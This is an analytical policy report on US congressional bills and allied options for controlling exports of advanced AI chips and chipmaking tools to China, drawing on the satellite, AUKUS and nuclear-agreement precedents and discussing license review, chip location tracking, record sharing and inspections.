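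Before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to two congressional committees and wait at least 30 days. It would have to certify that the sale would not harm American supply, national security or the American lead in installed computing power. It would also have to certify, with enforceable safeguards, that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organizations to assist its intelligence services, so officials might be unable to certify this honestly for any large Chinese company.

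The House text gives Congress only limited power to block a license. It bars the license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within the 30-day waiting period, but the president can veto that resolution, as he can one to end an IEEPA emergency. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, had the waiting period but no such clause, though Congress could still pass a law against a sale without one. Brian Mast, the House sponsor, compared the bill with the rules on foreign arms sales, under which Congress has never stopped a sale with a resolution of disapproval. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

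The notice alone could still affect chip sales. Administrations have delayed or changed arms sales after senior members of Congress objected, and BIS might do the same with a chip sale rather than defend it in public hearings. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present in committee, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review moved to the start of the application process so that it would not delay chip production.

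### How long the bans would last

The House text would cancel existing licenses for covered chips. BIS would then refuse all new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could shorten or prolong the ban by choosing when to submit it.

The House text sets no end date for the ban on restricted chips and includes no presidential waiver. BIS could change the thresholds starting 24 months after Commerce submitted the strategy, but only if it consulted Congress, won a majority vote of the agencies that review export licenses and found no harm to national security. If Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 March 2027, the general ban would end on 15 March 2027, but BIS could not change the thresholds until 1 March 2029, after the next president had taken office.

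The Senate's July version appears to be shorter and closer to current policy. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says this version extends the existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and codifies the controls in the H200 rule. Eastland reports that the final bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation that includes the B200, for at least 18 months. If the president signed it on 20 December 2026, the ban would last until at least 20 June 2028.

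Opinion in the administration has shifted. In January David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying the bill "handicaps" Trump's ability to position the United States against China. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, by November the White House had supplied language on Chinese use of overseas data centers but had not endorsed the bill.

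Nvidia and AMD argued that overly broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and cut American companies off from the market, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reports, citing Politico. The House text leaves the point open and would require the AI strategy to assess whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American designs. That assessment would be more useful before the thresholds are fixed.

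### Tracking exported chips

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It would direct Commerce to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a way to track their location or monitor the owner's inventory, according to Eastland.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signed message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network can delay the answer from a chip that is still in Singapore.

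An amendment from Representative Bill Huizenga (House Rules Committee, 2025) called for a study of further security methods, including whether they would slow chips down or create new vulnerabilities. Both concerns are fair. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking functions and "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building them into the chip.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. The requirement badly weakens the claim that tracking cannot work, though a determined smuggler could still disconnect the chips or try to alter the software.

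Location checks also cannot detect a Chinese company that rents chips located abroad, since the chips stay at their declared site. They are mainly useful for finding chips that have been moved elsewhere.

The effect on a joint regime would depend largely on who receives the records. Singapore has complained that American agencies gave its investigators little help, and sharing location data would partly address that complaint. If only BIS and Nvidia held the data, an allied government would host an American monitoring system in its data centers but could not check what the system reported. A partner might accept that for commercial clouds but refuse it for computers that its military or intelligence services use.

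### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have amended ECRA to forbid exporters of advanced chips from giving buyers in countries of concern, including China, priority over American buyers. It also stated a policy of denying licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or above. Sellers would have had to fill outstanding American orders first and could not have offered better prices abroad, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

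The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support. In January 2026, BIS adopted much of the same idea in the H200 rule, through the certifications on American supply. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the highest-end chips should go to American companies, a position close to the bill's purpose.

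The bill's priority rule was aimed at countries of concern, so it would not have required Nvidia to serve American buyers before Japanese or Dutch ones. But it would not have protected allied buyers from Chinese competition either. Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips and has orders for 60,000 from the United States, 30,000 from Japan and 40,000 from China. After filling the American orders, it could sell the remaining 40,000 chips to China and none to Japan.

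The H200 rule has the same gap, because its supply certifications cover only customers in the United States. Congress could close the gap by requiring exporters to fill orders from partner countries before orders from China. This would not disadvantage American buyers, and it would give a government that joined the controls a benefit its companies would notice.

### What happened to satellites

Commercial satellites are the best test of what happens when Congress writes an export control into statute. In the mid-1990s, after failed Chinese launches of American-built satellites, the manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped investigate the causes. Members of Congress feared that their help would also improve Chinese missiles. President Clinton had moved the licensing of communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996.

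In October 1998 Congress used the annual defense bill to put all satellites and their parts on the munitions list, effective March 1999. The president could no longer move them back as technology changed. The State Department had to license satellite sales to Britain or Canada under the same rules as other munitions. Late in 1999, Congress ordered faster treatment for close allies.

The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts controlled under American arms export rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. It stopped making that claim in 2013, after learning that American suppliers had sold it controlled parts as uncontrolled ones.

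American companies lost a good deal of business in those years, but estimates of the loss vary widely with the measure. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted the law changed, said the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. In The Space Review in 2006, Ryan Zelnio put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at an average of 83% before 1999 and about 50% afterwards.

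The trade group's figures start four years before the law took effect, so some of the fall may have come before the law. Demand for satellites also slumped when the telecoms boom ended in 2000 and 2001, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors with government support. Customers ordered only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change market shares sharply. The law probably caused part of the loss, since some buyers chose European satellites to avoid it, but the market figures cannot show how much.

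It is easier to establish that the correction was slow. In 2012 the State and Defense Departments reported that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Congress returned that decision to the president in the fiscal 2013 defense act, signed in January 2013, but kept a ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The main new rules took effect in November 2014, sixteen years after the original law. Market share since then is a poor measure of the reform's effect because SpaceX began building thousands of satellites for its own network.

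The comparison with AI chips has two weak points. First, the 1998 law burdened sales to friendly countries as well as to China, whereas AI OVERWATCH's bans apply only to countries of concern and companies based there. Second, European companies could already build good satellites, but no European or Japanese company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so lost Chinese sales would go mainly to Chinese designers such as Huawei rather than to companies in allied countries. Chipmaking tools are more like satellites, because Dutch and Japanese companies compete directly with American ones.

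### Whether allies gain from binding terms

The AI OVERWATCH Act's main benefit to allies would be to limit what Washington can trade away. If the defense bill becomes law before the truce with China expires on 10 January 2027, American negotiators could not lawfully offer Blackwell-class chips in return for more rare earths. The ban would apply to American companies first and cost them sales, which makes it better evidence of American intentions than a press release or a diplomatic assurance.

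An 18-month ban would offer modest assurance, though, because the Netherlands might need much of that time to negotiate and adopt a matching control, and the American one could expire soon after. The House text would last longer but leave officials less room to adjust.

The fixed thresholds would limit BIS's ability to loosen controls more than its ability to tighten them. BIS could still use its general powers under ECRA to control additional chips. The House text also covers anything BIS classifies under the existing list entry for AI chips, so the bill might automatically apply to items BIS adds to that entry. But BIS could not remove a chip from the statutory definition during the waiting period, even as part of a bargain with allies.

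This could matter in talks with the EU, whose new list sets its main threshold at a TPP of 6,000 rather than 4,800. A data-center chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a performance density of 5.0 would fall under the House bill but below both EU thresholds. If the two sides wanted a single list based on the EU's figures, US officials could not lawfully adopt those figures for China until the waiting period ended or Congress amended the act. They could ask the EU to adopt the lower figure instead, but they could offer no concession on the threshold in return.

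Supporters give another reason the bill would be good for allies. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for pairing oversight with "faster exports to trusted allies" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The April and June texts are narrower than this suggests. They would exempt "trusted United States persons" from some license requirements when they send chips to countries outside the embargoed group, if the chips stay under American ownership and control.

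A Japanese cloud company could not qualify for the exemption, and BIS would only have to "consider options" for extending it to certain allied countries. Under the House text, a trusted company also could not place most of its computing power outside the United States, and BIS's standards would have to include a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing. Close allies mostly don't need licenses for these chips now, so the exemption would matter more in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where it would favor American cloud companies over local ones.

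Congress could keep the restraint on China and still leave room for a joint regime. It could let BIS change a threshold early, with the same 30 days' notice to Congress, if the new threshold matched one the main supplier countries had agreed to apply. It could also open the trusted-company exemption to firms from countries that enforce equivalent controls, instead of leaving that to BIS's discretion.

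## Legal foundations for a standing regime

ECRA gives BIS enough authority to carry out a joint control on goods once allies agree to one. A standing regime would need more from American law, because its members would have to trust that controls could outlast the officials who negotiated them, exchange confidential licensing records, and allow inspections on their territory. Congress has already dealt with similar problems in arms and nuclear trade.

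### What each form of agreement would bind

| Form | Approval in the United States | What it binds | How the United States can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political understanding | None | Nobody legally; each government acts under its own law | At any time |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within existing powers | The United States under international law, without overriding a statute | The president can usually withdraw |
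| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber | The United States under international law, and its agencies as far as the approving statute provides | Disputed, unless the statute settles it |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The United States under international law, though courts may need a further statute to apply it | Presidents have withdrawn without the Senate |

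CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the January 2023 understanding with Japan and the Netherlands all rested on political commitments. Governments can make such commitments quickly and without publicity. Secrecy is now harder for the United States, because since September 2023 the State Department has had to report important non-binding instruments to Congress as well as binding agreements.

A president can make a binding executive agreement without a vote in Congress but cannot use it to change a statute. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement on Canadian potatoes because Congress had prescribed a different procedure for limiting imports. An agreement on chip controls would have firmer legal support, since ECRA calls for the United States to take part in multilateral export control agreements. But the agreement could not add services to ECRA's definition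 of an item.

A treaty may not bind the United States permanently. A later statute can override it in American courts, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The fiscal 2024 defense act forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows that restriction. Treaties are also slow to take effect. The United States signed defense trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007, and they came into force only in 2012 and 2013.

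Several chip suppliers would have trouble with a treaty too. Control of dual-use exports is largely an EU power, so the Netherlands might not be free to sign a binding agreement on its own. Taiwan has no formal diplomatic relations with the United States or most other suppliers. South Korea, however, needs an arrangement it can cite under its trade law. A published political commitment might suit all three, and Congress could then write into statute what American officials must do for countries that join.

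### Freeing arms trade with Australia and Britain

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its members wanted to develop weapons together, but American companies generally needed State Department licenses to send munitions even to close allies. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president exempt a country from licensing if a binding agreement obliges that country to make its controls "at least comparable" to American ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) explains. The president must certify this to two congressional committees at least 30 days before granting the exemption.

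Canada's older exemption shows how such a benefit can change an ally's controls. In April 1999 the State Department removed several types of munitions from the exemption, citing unauthorized exports and reexports. Canada agreed that October to improve its controls. After Canada did so, the department announced in 2001 that it was expanding the exemption significantly.

The fiscal 2024 defense act, signed in December 2023, required the president to exempt most commercial defense trade with Australia and Britain after certifying each country's controls. Such an exemption had previously been at the president's discretion. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that both countries qualified, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. The process took about eight months for two of the closest US partners, longer than the 150 days that the Senate version of the MATCH Act would give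 allies.

Australia passed a new statute to qualify. The Australian Department of Defence lists three activities for which people may now need permits:

- supplying controlled technology to non-exempt foreigners inside Australia
- passing on munitions and some sensitive dual-use items that have already left Australia
- providing services related to munitions to foreign nationals abroad

Australia accepted controls on reexports and services in exchange for easier trade. American negotiators also want such controls from chip-supplying allies. But Australia's new control on services covers only munitions, so it would not stop an Australian engineer from maintaining a commercial chip factory in China. Britain eased exports on its side of the arrangement with a general license, which companies can use without applying for each shipment.

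The Australian Department of Defence's *Generational export reforms to boost AUKUS trade and collaboration* (2024) estimated how much trade would qualify. European Security & Defence's *AUKUS trade breakthrough* (2024) reported the British defense ministry's estimate.

| Trade | Government estimate |
|---|---|
| American exports to Australia under the State Department's arms rules | Over 70% free of licensing |
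| American defense trade with Australia under the EAR | Over 80% free of licensing |
| Australian exports to the United States and Britain | About 900 permits removed, covering A$5 billion a year |
| British defense exports to Australia | About 200 permits removed, covering over A$129 million a year |
| All British defense exports under the new license | Up to £500 million a year |

Actual use started slowly. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian defence industry reaping the benefits of AUKUS trade reforms* (2025) reported more than 210 companies and over A$25 million in license-free exports after less than six months. That is about 1% of what the A$5 billion estimate implies for half a year, though the comparison is rough because a permit can cover more than a company ships.

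Paperwork probably explains part of the gap. The Australian Department of Defence's *Licence-free environment* says that exporters must register as authorized users, notify the department before each transfer, and get separate American certification for items under American arms rules. By December 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organizations had become authorized users, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The State Department also found that, over three months, about 18% of license requests for the two countries involved technologies on its exclusion list. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days.

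Some companies evidently kept applying for licenses they did not need, perhaps because a written approval feels safer, particularly when a mistake could bring penalties. In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use the exemptions, as the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026) describes, but the letters did not change the law. The *8th Report* (2026) of the British parliament's Defence Committee found that the partnership's work on advanced technology had stalled. It also criticized weak political leadership and gaps in industrial capacity, which easier licensing could not fix.

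The statute's wording also mattered. Because Congress wrote the exemption for Australia and Britain, the State Department refused a request to include Canada. Congress also said that the department "shall immediately exempt" qualifying trade, but the interim rule in the Federal Register (2024) kept requirements such as registration and recordkeeping. Some commenters thought the rule went beyond the statute, but the department replied that Congress had removed only the need for a license or other prior approval. An act for chips would have to specify which obligations it removes.

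BIS eased its own licensing without a new statute. In April 2024 it changed its rules so that exports to Australia and Britain would face nearly the same requirements as exports to Canada, The New Daily (2024) reported. But ECRA does not oblige BIS to ease licensing for a partner that has earned it.

### Nuclear supply and consent rights

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies generally cannot export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until it has a cooperation agreement with the United States. The law sets out nine guarantees for these agreements. A country without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, which means that international inspectors check its records and material. It also needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses what it has received, or transfers it to another country.

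The president sends each agreement to Congress with an assessment of its proliferation risks. An agreement with all nine guarantees can take effect after about 90 days of congressional session unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. If the president has waived one of the guarantees, Congress must vote to approve the agreement, as it did for India in 2008.

The requirement for American consent to retransfers resembles BIS's control over reexports, except that the other country has negotiated and agreed to it. A similar agreement could suit countries that host large data centers. The United States might promise Malaysia a steady supply of AI chips in return for customer checks, inspections and a requirement that operators get American consent before reselling the chips.

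The model suits the Netherlands and Japan less well. Washington mainly needs those countries to restrict exports of their own machines, whereas a section 123 agreement attaches conditions to American exports. The United States also had far more leverage over nuclear trade when it built this system. According to CNAS, American dominance of commercial nuclear energy in the 1970s helped Washington restrain nuclear programs in Taiwan and South Korea. American companies have no comparable dominance in lithography.

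Congress has also tried to change the terms after allies signed. In 1978 it strengthened the required guarantees and told the president to renegotiate existing agreements. Euratom, the European nuclear community, resisted giving the United States a new right of consent over reprocessing. Presidents kept trade going with yearly waivers, and a replacement agreement took effect only in 1996. The waivers prevented a serious break with Europe but also reduced the pressure to finish the talks.

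### Sharing license records with allies

A regime that coordinates licensing has to exchange information about companies' applications. For example, BIS might refuse to let Applied Materials sell a deposition tool to a Chinese factory because it has evidence of military work there. Unless Japanese officials learn of the refusal and the reasons for it, they may approve the sale of a similar tool by Tokyo Electron.

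Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires BIS to withhold license applications, decisions and related records from "public disclosure" unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. The subsection has rules for sharing these records with Congress, the Government Accountability Office and other federal agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

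BIS can probably share the records anyway, because giving a file to Japanese officials in confidence is not public disclosure. The subsection also protects information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement", so Congress apparently expected some exchange. A cautious government lawyer could still object that Congress provided for several recipients and left out allies. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information without legal authority. The secretary could remove most of the risk by issuing a decision that covers a whole category of exchanges.

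Congress avoided this doubt in the 2025 outbound investment law. The U.S. Code's *§ 4588. Exemption from disclosure* lists "any foreign governmental entity of a United States ally or partner" among the permitted recipients. Congress could add almost the same wording to ECRA.

Allies would also want to know who could see the records they send to the US government. ECRA protects those records from freedom of information requests. But the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can obtain license information on request, and the full committee can publish it if it decides that secrecy is "contrary to the national interest".

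The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power in a statement on 19 November 2026, quoted in RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), the released records showed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December and May. BIS had approved 879,868 of them by 11 May. Four companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The records did not show how many chips reached China.

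The release gave allied governments a detailed account of what Washington had approved while it was asking them to sell less. In a working regime, they would have learned this months earlier and in confidence. But the release showed that a committee can publish buyers' names and quantities on its own authority. If the Dutch government gave BIS some of ASML's license applications, a committee could probably publish those too. Dutch officials might therefore share only refusals, with prices and technical details removed. That would stop a company in another member country from unknowingly making a sale the Dutch had refused, but it would not show whether Dutch licensing was as strict as American licensing.

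### Inspections and the people to carry them out

ECRA authorizes BIS to inspect buyers before it grants a license and to verify after shipment where the goods went. But an American statute cannot oblige a foreign government to admit inspectors, so BIS needs the host government's consent. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can press for that consent by restricting the buyer. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List.

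This pressure makes sense when a government obstructs checks, but it would be a poor way to treat Singapore, which has offered to help. Members of a regime could let the host country's officials do the inspections and then accept one another's results. They would need a common procedure, such as matching the serial numbers of chips in a data center against export records. Congress could authorize BIS to rely on such checks, although BIS could probably do so already.

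Inspections and negotiations both need staff, but BIS has been losing experienced negotiators. Several House bills try to rebuild its capacity. The *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors strict controls, endorsed them before a committee meeting on 22 April 2026. One bill would station export control officers at American diplomatic posts to inspect buyers and work with foreign governments. Another would let BIS hire chip engineers and AI researchers at competitive pay, outside the normal civil service rules. A third would modernize BIS's computer systems to help it detect shell companies.

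These bills would help joint controls without imposing anything on allies. Their weakness is funding, since permission to hire engineers achieves little if BIS cannot pay them. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported in January that lawmakers were also seeking a larger budget for export control work.

The Defense Department has had similar trouble finding staff for international agreements. It made 303 acquisition-related arrangements with foreign partners, worth $64 billion, in fiscal years 2021 to 2025, according to GAO's *DOD Has Opportunities to Improve Internal Communication and Oversight* (2026). Both the number and value fell over the period, and officials cited staff shortages and long reviews among the reasons. Chip controls involve different work, but a small bureau negotiating with several governments at once would be at least as vulnerable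 to these problems.

### Proposals for a new regime

Wolf, the former Commerce official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at CSET, argued in *COCOM's daughter?* (2022) that a core group of democracies should create a fifth export control regime. The article came out in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Members of the new regime would agree on controls that Russia could veto in the regimes it belongs to. They would also address problems outside the existing regimes' mandates, such as China's use of commercial technology for its military.

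Under the proposal, governments would start small by signing a document recording the controls they had already imposed on Russia, then adopt a charter. Their first new control would restrict exports of unlisted goods for military uses in countries under arms embargoes. Members would ease controls on trade with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to their exports.

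Wolf and Weinstein thought most of the new legislation would be needed abroad. To join, each country would need legal authority to control items that no existing regime had listed, and to restrict named buyers and particular uses in specific countries. They considered ECRA broad enough for all the regime's objectives, but left open which other US statutes would help or harm the effort.

The EU and South Korea have since closed part of this gap. But the proposed first control would face a legal obstacle in Europe, because EU dual-use law probably does not treat China as subject to an arms embargo. Wolf and Weinstein were right about American authority over goods but too optimistic about American authority over services.

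In 2022, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and BIS head Alan Estevez said they were working to create a new regime (Export Compliance Daily, *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says*, 2022). Wolf (2023) asked the Senate to support the effort. No such regime had emerged by December 2026, although BIS had broad authority over goods throughout that time.

Some supporters of joint controls would rather not build a standing institution. In Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022), Tobin, a former White House official, recommended working with small sets of countries on one technology at a time. A group for chipmaking tools could begin with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, without waiting for countries that don't make them. But each group would need its own negotiators,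 and an ally could not easily trade a loss in one technology for a benefit in another.

### Whether law is the obstacle

CNAS argued in 2023 that the statutory language was already robust and that the difficulty was in applying it and coordinating with allies. It recommended a senior envoy for export controls, with support from Commerce and State. It also suggested using Wassenaar's group of technical experts to coordinate controls among willing members until a new regime was possible.

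The allied controls of 2022 and 2023 mostly support this view, and gaps in ECRA had little to do with allies' refusal to go further. A bill such as the STRIDE Act would add little. It would direct the Secretary of State to seek matching chip controls and report to Congress every quarter, but ECRA already directs the president to seek such controls.

The argument is weaker once allies have agreed. Skilled diplomats can promise that an American control will last, but they cannot stop a later administration from trading it away, guarantee that an exemption will continue, or remove the doubts about American engineers. Even CNAS wanted Congress to create and fund a Commerce Department unit to study the long-term economic effects of controls. Weak American law could therefore make a regime short-lived, though it does not explain why none exists.

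### What a statute could contain

Congress could open membership to any country that supplies an important chip, tool or component and has comparable controls. Setting criteria instead of naming countries would avoid the problem Canada encountered. A president might certify a government with weak controls as a political favor, so the statute should define what "comparable" covers, including how often the country grants licenses. Congress could also require the president to send it the certification 30 days in advance, as under the Arms Export Control Act.

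Once the administration had certified a country, BIS would have to exempt that country's companies from the matching American controls on foreign-made goods. Washington could then give up its leverage too early, as it did when it exempted Japan and the Netherlands in December 2024. To reduce that risk, Congress could split the exemption in two. A member would earn an exemption for new machines by controlling those machines, and a separate one for spare parts by restricting maintenance. BIS could suspend either exemption after consulting the member, or immediately in an emergency.

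The hardest clause to write would protect allies from the United States suddenly weakening an agreed control. Congress could require BIS to give members 90 days' notice first. BIS suspended the affiliates rule, for example, on 10 November 2025. If that rule had been an agreed control and BIS had given notice that day, the rule would have stayed in force until 8 February 2026, and allies would have had time to object or adjust their own rules.

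Presidents would complain that having to give notice before weakening a rule limited them in talks with Beijing, and sometimes they would be right. Allied companies also need Chinese rare earths, so the other members might welcome a quick deal, and the statute could waive the notice period if they agreed. Enforcing the notice period would be difficult because ECRA bars most lawsuits. Congress could instead forbid BIS to spend money on licenses under the weaker rule until the period ended, which would allow GAO to report a violation.

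A clause on services would give BIS clear authority over Americans who maintain advanced chip factories in China, and over the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. American toolmakers would object if ASML and Tokyo Electron could still do the same work. In response, Congress could let BIS license American engineers on the same terms that regime members apply to their own engineers. The American rule would then become stricter as allied rules did, but the least strict member could set the standard for everyone.

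Congress could authorize information sharing by copying the clause in the outbound investment law, but protecting allies' records from publication would be harder. A statute could require committees to consult a foreign government before releasing its records, but each chamber controls its own procedures and the Constitution protects members' speech in debate. Allies would probably withhold their most sensitive files whatever the statute required.

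Congress would have to provide the money, because BIS cannot charge application fees. The statute could authorize several years of funding for inspectors abroad and for staff to assess members' controls, but Congress would still have to appropriate it. If Congress did not, a country that had changed its law to join could wait months for BIS to finish reviewing its controls and grant the promised exemption.
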